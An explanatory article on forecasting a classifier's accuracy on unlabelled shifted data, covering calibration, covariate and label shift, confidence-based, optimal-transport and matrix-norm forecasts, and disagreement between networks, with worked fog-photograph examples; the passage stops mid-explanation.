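# Forecasting a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled shifted data from divergences between predictive distributions

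## Estimating accuracy when the new data have no labels

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers train it on examples labelled with their correct class, then measure its accuracy, the share of its answers that are right, on labelled examples they kept out of the training. This figure holds for data of the same kind, but in use a classifier often meets data of another kind, on which its accuracy may fall slightly or sharply. Measuring the new accuracy directly requires labels for the new data, which tend to be expensive or arrive late. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of loans, where a lender learns of a default only months after the decision to lend.

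Several families of methods try to forecast accuracy from the unlabelled data. In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) call this performance prediction, as opposed to performance testing, where labels are available. Their example is a diagnostic system trained on data from patients in Beijing and Shanghai, which hospitals in Guangzhou might adopt. The Guangzhou hospitals have images of their patients but no labels.

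An image classifier in fog makes a simpler example. Suppose it sorts photographs into ten classes such as ship, airplane and cat, and gets about 91 of every 100 clear photographs right. Then fog rolls in, and the camera delivers 10,000 photographs that nobody has labelled. Accuracy on them could be 88 percent or 50. The forecaster has:

- source data: clear photographs with labels, distributed like the training set;
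- target data: the foggy photographs, without labels;
- one or more trained models to run on both.

The foggy photographs have no labels. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) defines the aim as making |M̂ − M\*| small, where M\* is the true performance on the whole target set and M̂ is the estimate. The forecaster also has to assume something about how the data changed, since no method can work on every shift. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) groups the signals in use into agreement between predictions, confidence statistics, and changes in the distribution of predictions. It still calls the task "highly challenging".

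### Predicted probabilities and calibration

For each photograph the network computes a score zₖ for every class k. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. With only three classes, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for ship, airplane and bird become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The list of probabilities for one input is its predictive distribution. The class with the highest probability, here ship, is the top class, and its probability is the model's confidence. A photograph of the same scene in fog might have scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.4, which become 0.42, 0.35 and 0.23. The top class is still ship. Accuracy is the share of inputs whose top class equals the label, so both photographs count the same. The error rate is 1 minus accuracy.

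A confidence of 0.67 can be read as a 67 percent chance of being right only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. To check calibration on real data, they group predictions by confidence and count the correct ones in each group. The table applies this check to invented numbers for 1,000 scenes, each photographed once in clear weather and once in fog.

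| Average confidence in the group | Clear: photographs | Clear: right | Fog: photographs | Fog: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100 | 60 (60%) | 300 | 135 (45%) |
| 0.80 | 200 | 160 (80%) | 300 | 180 (60%) |
| 0.98 | 700 | 686 (98%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All | 1,000 | 906 (90.6%) | 1,000 | 635 (63.5%) |

In clear weather the model is perfectly calibrated, so its average confidence equals its accuracy, 0.906. In fog its average confidence drops to 0.812 and its accuracy to 0.635. Expected calibration error, the usual summary of calibration, averages the groups' gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. It is 0 for the clear photographs and 0.177 for the foggy ones.

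Real networks are often more overconfident than this one even before any shift. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer network's average confidence was well above its accuracy on unshifted test images. Shift adds to the problem. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports that calibration error rises steadily with the severity of image corruption for every method it compares, including methods built to correct this error. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that confidence exceeds accuracy by an average of 0.38 under noise corruptions.

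The same fall in accuracy can come with different falls in confidence, so a forecaster can't correct for the difference with a fixed ratio. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compares two changes that lower a model's accuracy by the same amount. One corrupts the images, and the other uses clean images of subtypes that were missing from training (for a dog classifier, this would be a new breed). Confidence fell by an average of 17.3 points on the corrupted images but only 9.9 on the new subtypes.

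### What can change between source and target

Fog is a case of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same, so a photograph of a ship in fog is still labelled "ship". Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, write this as q(x, y) = q(x) p(y|x), where x is the input, y the label, p the source distribution and q the target distribution. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) uses corrupted images because they alter the picture without changing the task. The assumption that p(y|x) stays the same is hard to check, however, because a set of clear photographs contains almost nothing that resembles dense fog and so offers little evidence about p(y|x) there.

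Under label shift, the proportions of the classes change but the distribution of inputs within each class does not, so q(x, y) = q(y) p(x|y). *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) makes the same assumption. Suppose the camera moves from a harbour to a back yard, and the classifier is still right on 97 percent of ships and 85 percent of cats. Its overall accuracy is 91 percent on an even mix of the two, but 86.2 percent when there are nine cats to every ship.

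The relation between input and label can change too, which many papers call concept shift or concept drift. In *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, Krizhevsky describes a collection of small labelled images that counts SUVs as automobiles and only big trucks as trucks. If its users decided that an SUV is a truck, the images would stay the same but some right answers would become wrong. The network's outputs would not change, so any forecast computed from them would not change either. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) constructs a purer case by adding random errors to the labels while keeping the distribution of inputs exactly the same. Yu and colleagues describe experiments in which changes of this kind were common in tabular data, such as taxi and accident records, whereas covariate shift dominates in images and text.

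The forecaster may not know which change has occurred, and a wrong guess can make the forecast worse than assuming no change. Leest and colleagues simulated two changes in data from a music service, with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave. In the first, listeners became less active. In the second, a failed join between database tables recorded zero activity for a random half of them, though their behaviour had not changed. The researchers used importance weighting to forecast the model's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. Importance weighting reweights the labelled source examples until their inputs resemble the target's, so it relies on covariate shift. Its forecast was off by 0.01 in the first simulation and by 0.16 in the second, where assuming no change would have been off by only 0.09.

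### Three tasks that resemble each other

Forecasting accuracy over a dataset yields one number, say 70 percent for the 10,000 foggy photographs, but doesn't identify which 3,000 answers are wrong. Flagging individual wrong answers is harder in one respect, because a method's mistakes no longer cancel out. A method that mistakes 500 right answers for wrong ones and 500 wrong answers for right ones misjudges 1,000 answers, yet its count of right answers is still exact.

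Detecting that the data have shifted is a separate problem that does not involve accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues use a statistical test of whether source and target inputs come from the same distribution. They point out that the result does not establish whether any one input is unusual, and that many shifts in practice are benign. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) lists five datasets with real shifts that caused no appreciable drop in performance, including road scenes from different locations and Yelp reviews from different users and times. Leest and colleagues note that engineers use measures of drift to stand in for lost performance, despite "their weak correlation with actual performance loss".

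A measure that detects distribution shift well can still forecast accuracy poorly. *Beyond Top-Class Agreement* (Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick, 2023) compared three measures of the divergence between two models' predictive distributions. On corrupted images with 100 classes, the measure that best separated corrupted from clean images gave the worst forecasts of accuracy.

### How to score a forecast

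Mean absolute error is the average distance between forecast and true accuracy, in percentage points. A forecast of 75 percent where the truth is 70 is off by 5 points, whatever the direction. In one test in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, forecasts that simply averaged the model's confidence had a mean absolute error of 9.1 points. Mean absolute percentage error divides each distance by the true value before averaging, so the same 5 points weigh more where the true value is small. The two can rank methods in opposite order, as in this invented case:

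| | True accuracy | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 90% | 82% | 89% |
| Dense fog | 30% | 33% | 36% |
| Mean absolute error | | 5.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Mean absolute percentage error | | 9.4% | 10.6% |

B has the smaller average error in points, but A has the smaller average percentage error, because B's 6-point miss in dense fog is a fifth of the true accuracy of 30 percent. Dividing by the true error rates, 10 and 70 percent, instead of the accuracies raises A's percentage error to about 42 and lowers B's to about 9. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports errors in points and Schirmer and colleagues report percentage errors, so an error of 2 in both papers would not mean equally good forecasts.

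R squared is the share of the variation in one quantity that a fitted line explains, from 0 to 1. Baek and colleagues treat values of at least 0.95 as a strong linear relation and values of at most 0.75 as a weak one. Forecasts can have a high R squared and still be inaccurate. If every forecast were exactly 20 percentage points too high, a line through forecasts and true accuracies would fit perfectly, with an R squared of 1, but the mean absolute error would be 20 percentage points.

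The usual score for detection is ROC-AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms at every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen foggy photograph gets a higher shift score than a randomly chosen clear one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The same measure works for flagging wrong answers, with wrong and right answers in place of foggy and clear photographs.

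### The test data

Most of the experiments use small images. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky describes, has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images but 100 classes, so each class has 500 training images instead of 5,000.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, used algorithms to corrupt the images in standard test sets. The corruptions include noise, blur, weather effects such as fog that differs from image to image, and digital artefacts such as heavy JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) lists 19 corruption types in the corrupted CIFAR sets, of which Schirmer and colleagues used 18. In the data release,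 *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), every severity level contains the same 10,000 test images, and one file of labels serves them all. Researchers can test a forecast on these sets by withholding the labels while they compute it, then using them to grade it.

Severity 3 of one corruption may be harder than severity 3 of another. Hendrycks and Dietterich observe that fog often hides an object's class more than a change in brightness does, and *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) gives the same warning about the corruptions it introduces.

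Koh and colleagues' WILDS benchmark contains ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts. In some, the target data come from places absent from the training data, such as tissue slides from a new hospital or wildlife photographs from new cameras. In others, the same groups appear in both training and target data, but in different proportions. One dataset of satellite images combines both kinds of shift, and the benchmark's example model for it has 55.3 percent accuracy on the Americas and 32.8 percent on Africa. Koh and colleagues built the collection partly because models that are robust to synthetic corruption may not be robust to natural shifts. They included only shifts that substantially lower performance, so a method that always forecasts a drop will get the direction right on all ten datasets.

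## Forecasts from one model's own output probabilities

The forecasts that take the least compute need only one classifier, and most of them start from its confidence. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the classifier now has just two classes, ship and airplane. It has processed ten clear photographs with labels, five of each class, and ten foggy ones without labels, though a real forecast would use thousands. It called five of the clear photographs ships and five airplanes, and got eight of the ten right. The table lists each set in order of confidence.

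| Clear: confidence | Clear: right? | Fog: confidence | Fog: top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | yes | 0.99 | ship |
| 0.98 | yes | 0.97 | ship |
| 0.97 | yes | 0.95 | ship |
| 0.96 | yes | 0.94 | ship |
| 0.95 | yes | 0.92 | ship |
| 0.93 | yes | 0.88 | ship |
| 0.90 | no | 0.83 | ship |
| 0.85 | yes | 0.60 | ship |
| 0.72 | yes | 0.58 | airplane |
| 0.55 | no | 0.54 | ship |
| Average 0.88 | 8 of 10 | Average 0.82 | unknown |

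### Three forecasts from confidence

Average confidence is both the name of the simplest method and its formula. The forecast of accuracy is the mean confidence on the target data:

forecast = (1/n) Σᵢ maxₖ pₖ(xᵢ)

This gives a forecast of 82 percent for the foggy photographs. The forecast would be right if the model were calibrated, but there is reason to doubt that, because on the clear photographs its average confidence is 0.88 and only 80 percent of its answers are right.

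Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed a correction, the difference of confidences. It starts from the accuracy on the source data and subtracts the fall in average confidence:

forecast = source accuracy − (source confidence − target confidence)

Here that is 0.80 − (0.88 − 0.82), or 74 percent. This subtracts the 6 points of overconfidence found on the clear photographs from the forecast for the foggy ones.

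Guillory and colleagues also used the fall in confidence in a regression, working with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They fitted a line from the fall in confidence to the known fall in accuracy on artificially altered images, then applied it to natural shifts, such as sketches and video frames. Assuming that accuracy would stay the same on these natural shifts would have overestimated it by 23 points, on average over the models. The regression had about 46 percent less error than the other methods they tried. Some of those methods used distances between the network's internal features on source and target images. They worked on new kinds of artificial alteration but did worse than plain average confidence on the natural shifts.

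Average thresholded confidence replaces the averages with a count. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, choose a threshold t that satisfies

share of source inputs with score below t = source error rate

and then keep t fixed:

forecast error rate = share of target inputs with score below t

With confidence as the score, two of the ten clear photographs must fall below t, because the model got two wrong. Any value between 0.72 and 0.85 works, such as 0.80. Seven foggy photographs have a confidence above 0.80, so the forecast is 70 percent. Only the counts have to match. The two clear photographs below t are not the same two that the model got wrong, one of which has a confidence of 0.90.

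The score can also be negative entropy, Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, which depends on all the probabilities. The distributions (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have equal confidence, but the second has lower negative entropy because it is spread over three classes. With only two classes, both scores rank the inputs in the same order, so the forecasts are the same. In tests on image and text datasets, Garg and colleagues found their forecasts two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. However, users must set the threshold again for each new model, which *Learning to Evaluate* describes as a drawback.

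Now suppose we obtain the labels for the foggy photographs. Five of the photographs show ships and five show airplanes. The model classified all the ships correctly but only one airplane. It classified the other four airplanes as ships, with confidences of 0.95, 0.88, 0.60 and 0.54. Its accuracy is therefore 60 percent, so the forecasts of 82, 74 and 70 percent were all too high.

### Why overconfidence makes the forecasts too high

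If the model is overconfident in fog, average confidence overstates its accuracy by exactly that much.

The difference of confidences removes only the overconfidence already present on the source data. It is exact if the gap between confidence and accuracy stays the same size, but the gap usually grows under shift. In the earlier example of 1,000 scenes, the correction would do nothing because the model was not overconfident in clear weather.

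A threshold is less sensitive, because all confidences above it count equally, whether 0.85 or 0.99. The count is right when there are as many wrong answers above the threshold as right answers below it. In the fog example, two wrong answers lie above 0.80 and one right answer lies below it, so the forecast is one photograph too high. This surplus grows as a shift produces more wrong answers above the threshold.

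Part of the overconfidence comes from the softmax function. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *MANO*, point out that its exponential magnifies errors in the scores. If fog wrongly adds 2 to the score for "ship", the exponential multiplies that class's weight by about 7.4 before normalisation.

Better calibration on the source data can't guarantee an accurate forecast, because the same outputs on the target data are compatible with very different accuracies. If the ten foggy photographs had shown nine ships and one airplane, the classifier could have given the same outputs and been right on all ten. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, even with complete knowledge of the labelled source distribution and the target inputs, nobody can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target without further assumptions that determine how labels relate to inputs there. They construct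 a case in which the same data fit both covariate shift and label shift, and the two imply different error rates.

### Class proportions as extra evidence

None of the three forecasts in the fog example used the proportion of photographs that the model assigned to each class. The model called nine of the ten foggy photographs ships, although ships made up half of the clear ones. Unless ships are more common in the foggy photographs, some of those nine answers must be wrong.

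Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, build this into a forecast called confidence optimal transport. Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost. Here it turns the model's predictive distributions on the target data into a set of labels with the source proportions, in four steps:

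1. Write down as many labels as there are target inputs, in the proportions of the source data. For the ten foggy photographs that means five ship labels and five airplane labels.
2. Compute the cost of pairing each predictive distribution with each label. The label counts as probability 1 on its class, and the cost is the largest difference in the probability of any class. An output of 0.83 for ship and 0.17 for airplane costs 0.17 to pair with a ship label and 0.83 to pair with an airplane label.
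3. Find the pairing with the lowest total cost.
4. Take the average cost of the pairs as the forecast error rate.

In symbols, with π for a pairing and y for the labels:

forecast error rate = min over π of (1/n) Σᵢ maxₖ |pₖ(xᵢ) − yₖ(π(i))|

One airplane label goes to the photograph that the model called an airplane, at a cost of 0.42. The other four have to go to photographs that it called ships. The lowest-cost choices are the four with the least confident predictions, at costs of 0.54, 0.60, 0.83 and 0.88. The five remaining photographs get the ship labels, at a combined cost of 0.23. The total is 3.50, so the forecast is an error rate of 35 percent, or an accuracy of 65 percent. This accuracy is still too high, but it is closer than the other three forecasts.

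Average confidence is a special case of the transport forecast. If every output could be paired with its own top class, each transport cost would be 1 minus the confidence, and the average would be 0.18, the error rate that average confidence forecasts. Lu and colleagues prove that no other set of labels gives a lower average cost, so the transport forecast of the error rate can never be lower than the average-confidence forecast.

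Lu and colleagues call the distance between the predicted and the true class proportions pseudo-label shift. In the example it is 0.4, because the model called 90 percent of the photographs ships and the true share was 50 percent. The true error rate can't be smaller than this, since at least 40 percent of the photographs must have the wrong class. The true proportions therefore rule out the 18 percent error rate that average confidence forecast. The transport forecast has a weaker guarantee. It is at least half the pseudo-label shift, here 20 percent, if the source and target class proportions are equal. The bound is only half because an output that barely favours ship is almost as close to an airplane label as to a ship label. On corrupted CIFAR images, Lu and colleagues found that the forecasting error of average confidence rose strongly with pseudo-label shift, whereas that of the transport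 forecast depended on it only weakly.

The transport forecast assumes that the target has the same class proportions as the source. If the foggy photographs actually showed nine ships and one airplane, and the model classified them all correctly, the forecast would still be 65 percent, which is 35 points too low. Lu and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for most natural shifts.

Lu and colleagues also offer a version with a threshold, because a few very large costs can dominate an average. They choose the threshold so that the share of source-data costs above it equals the error rate on that data. On the clear photographs, two costs, 0.28 and 0.45, exceed a threshold of 0.20. In fog, five costs exceed it, so the forecast is 50 percent, this time 10 points too low. On the eleven image and text datasets they tested, the thresholded version was generally the better of the two, with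 errors up to three times smaller than those of earlier methods.

Finding the best pairing takes more computation than taking an average, because the time required grows with the cube of the number of inputs. *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport* (2023), an earlier version of the work, found that batches of 2,000 inputs were sufficient, so a large dataset can be split into batches.

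### Summaries of the prediction matrix

The predictive distributions for n inputs and K classes form a matrix P, with one row for each input and one column for each class. *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* (2023) condenses it into a single number, the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. Roughly, these measure how far the rows extend in each independent direction, and if all rows are alike only one of them is above zero. Dividing by the largest possible value makes datasets of different sizes comparable:

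score = ‖P‖∗ / √(min(n, K) · n)

The score rises with confidence and with dispersity, which is the spread of predictions over the classes. With two classes, a model scores 1 if it makes every prediction with full confidence and splits its predictions evenly between ship and airplane. It scores 0.71 if it predicts ship for every photograph with full confidence, and 0.5 if it gives both classes a probability of 0.5 for every photograph. Average confidence would be 1 in both of the first two cases. The ten foggy photographs score 0.76.

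MaNo, the method of Xie and colleagues, also summarises the whole matrix, but does so entry by entry:

score = ((1/nK) Σᵢ Σₖ qₖ(xᵢ)⁴)^(1/4)

The fourth power gives most of the weight to large entries. MaNo's main contribution is how it computes the values q, which replace the softmax probabilities. Where it treats the model as poorly calibrated, it replaces exp(z) with 1 + z + z²/2, the first three terms of the exponential's series. Scores of 8, 4 and 0 then become 0.75, 0.24 and 0.02 instead of 0.98, 0.02 and less than 0.001. Xie and colleagues compared the two functions on a network that was well calibrated on one dataset and poorly calibrated on another. The exponential worked only on the first dataset, and the polynomial only on the second.

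Without labels, the forecaster doesn't know which case applies. MaNo measures how far the predictive distributions are from uniform on average, and keeps the exponential if the distance is large. It would therefore also keep the exponential for a model that is confidently wrong. MaNo's score also depends only on confidence, so a model that is certain of every answer scores 0.84 whether it calls everything a ship or divides its answers evenly across the classes.

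Both scores have to be converted into accuracy forecasts, since a nuclear norm of 0.76 does not mean 76 percent accuracy. The conversion requires computing the score on several labelled shifted datasets, usually artificially corrupted ones, and fitting a line from score to accuracy. The forecast's reliability is limited by how closely those datasets match the new shift.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

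Three recent studies compare these methods on quite different data. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) measures how closely twelve scores followed a model's accuracy across many altered versions of the images, for each of 16 combinations of model and image collection. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) measures errors in points over 197 shifts. Of these, 190 were corruptions of CIFAR images, tested on classifiers trained on sets where some classes were 100 times as common as others. The other seven were collections of skin lesion images from institutions that had contributed no training data.

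In the third study, *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used 71 recordings that a coastal radar in Yantai, China, made over three days in varying seas. They trained eight networks, each on a single recording, to tell targets from sea clutter (echoes from the waves). They then forecast each network's error rate on the other 70 recordings.

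| | Deng and colleagues: R squared | Li and colleagues: error in points | Zang and colleagues, 2 classes: error in points | Zang and colleagues, 5 classes: error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.863 | 7.33 (rescaled) | 32.17 | 38.28 |
| Difference of confidences | 0.865 | 10.40 | 31.45 | 35.11 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 0.891 | 4.38 | 27.09 | 31.82 |
| Optimal transport | 0.971 | not tested | 3.76 | 9.51 |
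| Optimal transport with threshold | not tested | not tested | 2.17 | 6.20 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.984 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| MaNo | 0.882 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

For a single model, the difference of confidences shifts every average-confidence forecast by the same amount. This shift can greatly change the errors but hardly affects how well a line fits, so the two methods have almost the same R squared.

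The averages also hide large differences between models. For ConvNeXt, an image network, on corrupted ImageNet images, Deng and colleagues found an R squared of 0.543 for average confidence, 0.409 for thresholded confidence and 0.391 for MaNo, against 0.967 for the nuclear norm. But on corruptions that depend on scene depth, such as fog that thickens with distance, thresholded confidence slightly outperformed the nuclear norm, with an average of 0.985 against 0.975.

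Confidence did worst when used to choose among models. Deng and colleagues ranked 65 networks on very noisy CIFAR-10 images and measured how well the ranking matched the true order, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.049 for average confidence and 0.220 for thresholded confidence, but 0.939 for the nuclear norm and 0.955 for optimal transport. On newly collected test images in the style of CIFAR-10, without added noise, thresholded confidence had a correlation of 0.992, higher than either the nuclear norm or optimal transport.

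Li and colleagues report more favourable results for confidence, provided it is adjusted first. They calculate average confidence after temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number before the softmax, chosen so that average confidence equals accuracy on the source data. Unadjusted confidence consistently overestimated accuracy. A single number cannot correct each class separately, and a network trained on classes of unequal size tends to be overconfident when it predicts a common class and underconfident when it predicts a rare one. Giving each predicted class its own threshold lowered the error of thresholded confidence from 4.38 to 3.50 points, and giving each class its own temperature as well lowered it to 2.93.

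These adjustments still depend on the class proportions. When Li and colleagues restricted the target to the two rarest classes of their imbalanced CIFAR-10 set, the error was 27.0 points with the same settings for all classes and 21.7 points with separate settings for each class. They recommend labelling a small sample of the target data if the shift may be severe.

The radar errors look much larger partly because of how Zang and colleagues average them. They group the recordings by true error rate and weight every group equally, so a few recordings on which a network failed badly count as much as many on which it did well. Confidence is least reliable on the recordings where the network failed badly. In rough seas, the networks stayed confident while misclassifying echoes, and the error of average confidence grew with pseudo-label shift. The error of the transport forecast did not grow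 with that shift and mostly stayed below 10 points.

The radar study is strong evidence that comparing outputs with the training labels can succeed where confidence fails, but its conditions favour the method. Zang and colleagues assume that the sea changes between training and use while the proportions of targets and clutter hardly change. Deng and colleagues tested changes in class proportions by removing images from some classes in corrupted ImageNet data. Optimal transport and the nuclear norm became less reliable once the rarest class had less than 0.4 times as many images as the most common one. Average confidence and the difference of confidences stayed closely related to accuracy throughout. A forecaster who expects the mix of classes to change therefore has a reason to prefer these two methods, even though they did worst on the radar data.

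Stable proportions aren't sufficient either, because mistakes can cancel out in the class totals, as Zang and colleagues acknowledge. If a model confidently called every ship an airplane and every airplane a ship, all its predictions would be wrong, but on an even mix of the two they would still be evenly split. Average confidence and optimal transport would both forecast an accuracy near 100 percent.

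## Two networks trained alike, whose disagreement matches their error

When a network is confidently wrong, its own probabilities don't show the error, but a second network may classify the same photograph differently. Top-class disagreement is the share of inputs on which two models predict different classes. Computing it requires only the models' predicted classes, not labels or probabilities.

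Two networks with the same error rate e can disagree on anything from 0 to 2e of the inputs, so disagreement alone does not determine the error rate. Suppose each network misclassifies 10 of 100 photographs. If they make identical mistakes, they disagree on none. If they misclassify the same 10 photographs but choose different wrong classes, they disagree on 10. If they have no misclassified photographs in common, they disagree on 20, which is the maximum because at least one network must be wrong wherever they differ.

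In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained pairs of classifiers in the same way on random halves or smaller subsets of a training set, with no examples in common. On new data of the same kind, the two classifiers agreed about as often as either one was right, so their disagreement rate was close to the error rate of either. Nakkiran and Bansal call this the agreement property. It held for ResNet18, a common 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It also held approximately for decision trees on 92 other classification tasks, and for weak classifiers that made many mistakes.

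In the experiments, two classifiers that were each right half the time on a task with ten classes agreed on about 50 percent of inputs. Two plausible assumptions would lead to different figures. If the classifiers' mistakes were independent and evenly spread over the wrong classes, they would agree on about 28 percent of inputs: 25 percent where both are right and 3 percent where both choose the same wrong class. If they had learned much the same things from similar data, they would agree on far more than 50 percent.

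Nakkiran and Bansal connect this to a broader pattern. A network that fits its training labels perfectly tends to reproduce the statistics of those labels on new data, including their errors. In one experiment, they relabelled 30 percent of the training cats as objects and trained a network to separate animals from objects. It classified about 30 percent of new cats as objects, while its answers for other animals were largely unaffected. If a network's answers resemble real labels this closely, comparing a second network with it is much like comparing the second network with the labels.

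The idea is easiest to see in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar training example. Each prediction is therefore a real label from another input. Nakkiran and Bansal prove the agreement property for this classifier under certain assumptions, but it remains a conjecture for neural networks.

They also ruled out a simpler explanation, that every network classifies the easy images correctly and guesses at random on the rest. With ten classes, a random guess is wrong 90 percent of the time and two random guesses differ 90 percent of the time, so error and disagreement would match on every image. But on some real images the networks disagreed more often than they were wrong, and on others less often. The two rates match only when averaged over the dataset, so disagreement on a single image is not a reliable estimate of the chance that it is misclassified.

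### The same training data with different random seeds

Training the two networks on separate data leaves each with at most half of the labelled examples. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) gave both networks the same examples and changed only the random seed, which determines a network's initial weights and the order in which it processes the training images. The networks' disagreement rate still closely matched their test error, although networks this similar might be expected to make the same mistakes and rarely disagree.

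The researchers trained pairs of ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They compared four sources of randomness: different training data and initial weights, different data only, different initial weights only, and different data order only. For each, they varied the network's width, learning rate, weight decay and batch size, and whether training used altered copies of the images. Each variant produced one point on a plot of error against disagreement.

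The error was typically 0.9 to 1 times the disagreement when the two networks were trained on different data, and 1 to 1.3 times when they were trained on the same data. Two networks trained on the same data that disagree on 10 percent of images would therefore have an error rate of about 10 to 13 percent. The table gives averages over 100 networks for each source of randomness, with 10,000 training images.

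| What differed between the networks | CIFAR-10: error | CIFAR-10: disagreement | CIFAR-100: error | CIFAR-100: disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| Data only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 68.2% | 69.8% |
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 68.1% | 59.5% |
| Order only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 67.9% | 58.8% |

Training both networks on the same data makes their mistakes more alike. This effect is small on CIFAR-10 but about 9 percentage points on CIFAR-100, where using the disagreement rate as the forecast would noticeably underestimate the error.

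Disagreement also tracked the small differences in error between variants of the network. On CIFAR-10, R squared was at least 0.94 for all four sources of randomness. It was this high partly because networks trained with altered copies of the images differed greatly from those trained without them. Within each of these groups, R squared was about 0.73 for pairs that differed only in the order of their training data.

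One pair of networks gives a usable estimate, but averaging over several pairs gives a better one. In a test on CIFAR-10 with different initial weights, the gap between error and disagreement averaged 11 percent of their mean for a single pair and 3 percent for the average of four pairs. The match was also worse for fully connected networks trained on all of MNIST, an easy collection of handwritten digits, but the close match returned when Jiang and colleagues cut the training set to 2,000 images.

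### Photographs, art, cartoons and sketches

In all these tests the new images resembled the training images. Nakkiran and Bansal warned that the agreement property degrades on other data, which makes it less useful for estimating error there. Jiang and colleagues tested this on PACS, a collection of pictures in four styles that share seven classes. They took pairs of ResNet50 networks pretrained on ImageNet, trained both networks in each pair on the same pictures from one style, and tested them on all four styles. Each cell in the table gives the average error rate, then the disagreement, in percent.

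| Trained on | Tested on photos | Tested on art | Tested on cartoons | Tested on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | 2.5 / 3.2 | 33.2 / 26.5 | 67.2 / 21.0 | 71.8 / 25.0 |
| Art | 5.1 / 5.9 | 5.2 / 6.9 | 32.3 / 25.2 | 38.7 / 36.4 |
| Cartoons | 13.6 / 13.3 | 25.6 / 25.3 | 3.0 / 3.8 | 26.7 / 24.0 |
| Sketches | 52.0 / 29.1 | 51.9 / 41.4 | 30.6 / 25.6 | 4.4 / 4.6 |

For networks trained on cartoons, disagreement would have forecast the error on art closely, since they disagreed on 25.3 percent of the art and got 25.6 percent wrong. Networks trained on photographs disagreed on 21 percent of the cartoons, which would have forecast an accuracy of 79 percent, but their true accuracy was 33 percent. The two networks agreed on 79 percent of the cartoons and could both be right on at most 33 percent, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 46 percent.

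In every large miss in the table, disagreement is lower than error. A forecast from disagreement fails when a shift leads both networks to the same mistake, and it then overstates the classifier's accuracy. Disagreement alone does not distinguish good forecasts from bad ones. Disagreement was 25.3 percent for cartoon-trained networks on art and 25.0 percent for photo-trained networks on sketches, but the error rates were 26 and 72 percent.

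Disagreement often matched error less closely for networks that started from random weights than for networks that started from the same ImageNet weights. This may be surprising, because networks that share ImageNet weights differ at the start only in their final layer, which could lead them to make the same mistakes. When the networks that started from random weights were trained on photographs, art or cartoons and tested on another style, their error exceeded their disagreement by 10 to 54 points.

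### Why calibration makes the two rates equal

Jiang and colleagues define the generalization disagreement equality as

average disagreement of two networks = average error rate of one network

The averages run over the ensemble of all networks that the training procedure could produce with different seeds. For each input, the ensemble's vote share for a class is the fraction of networks that predict that class. The proof of the equality assumes that these vote shares are calibrated on the test data. For example, among all photographs that 80 percent of the networks classify as ships, 80 percent must show ships.

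Suppose the other 20 percent of the votes on those photographs go to airplane. For two networks picked at random, the chance that the first votes ship and the second votes airplane is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The reverse order has the same chance, so the two networks disagree with probability 0.32.

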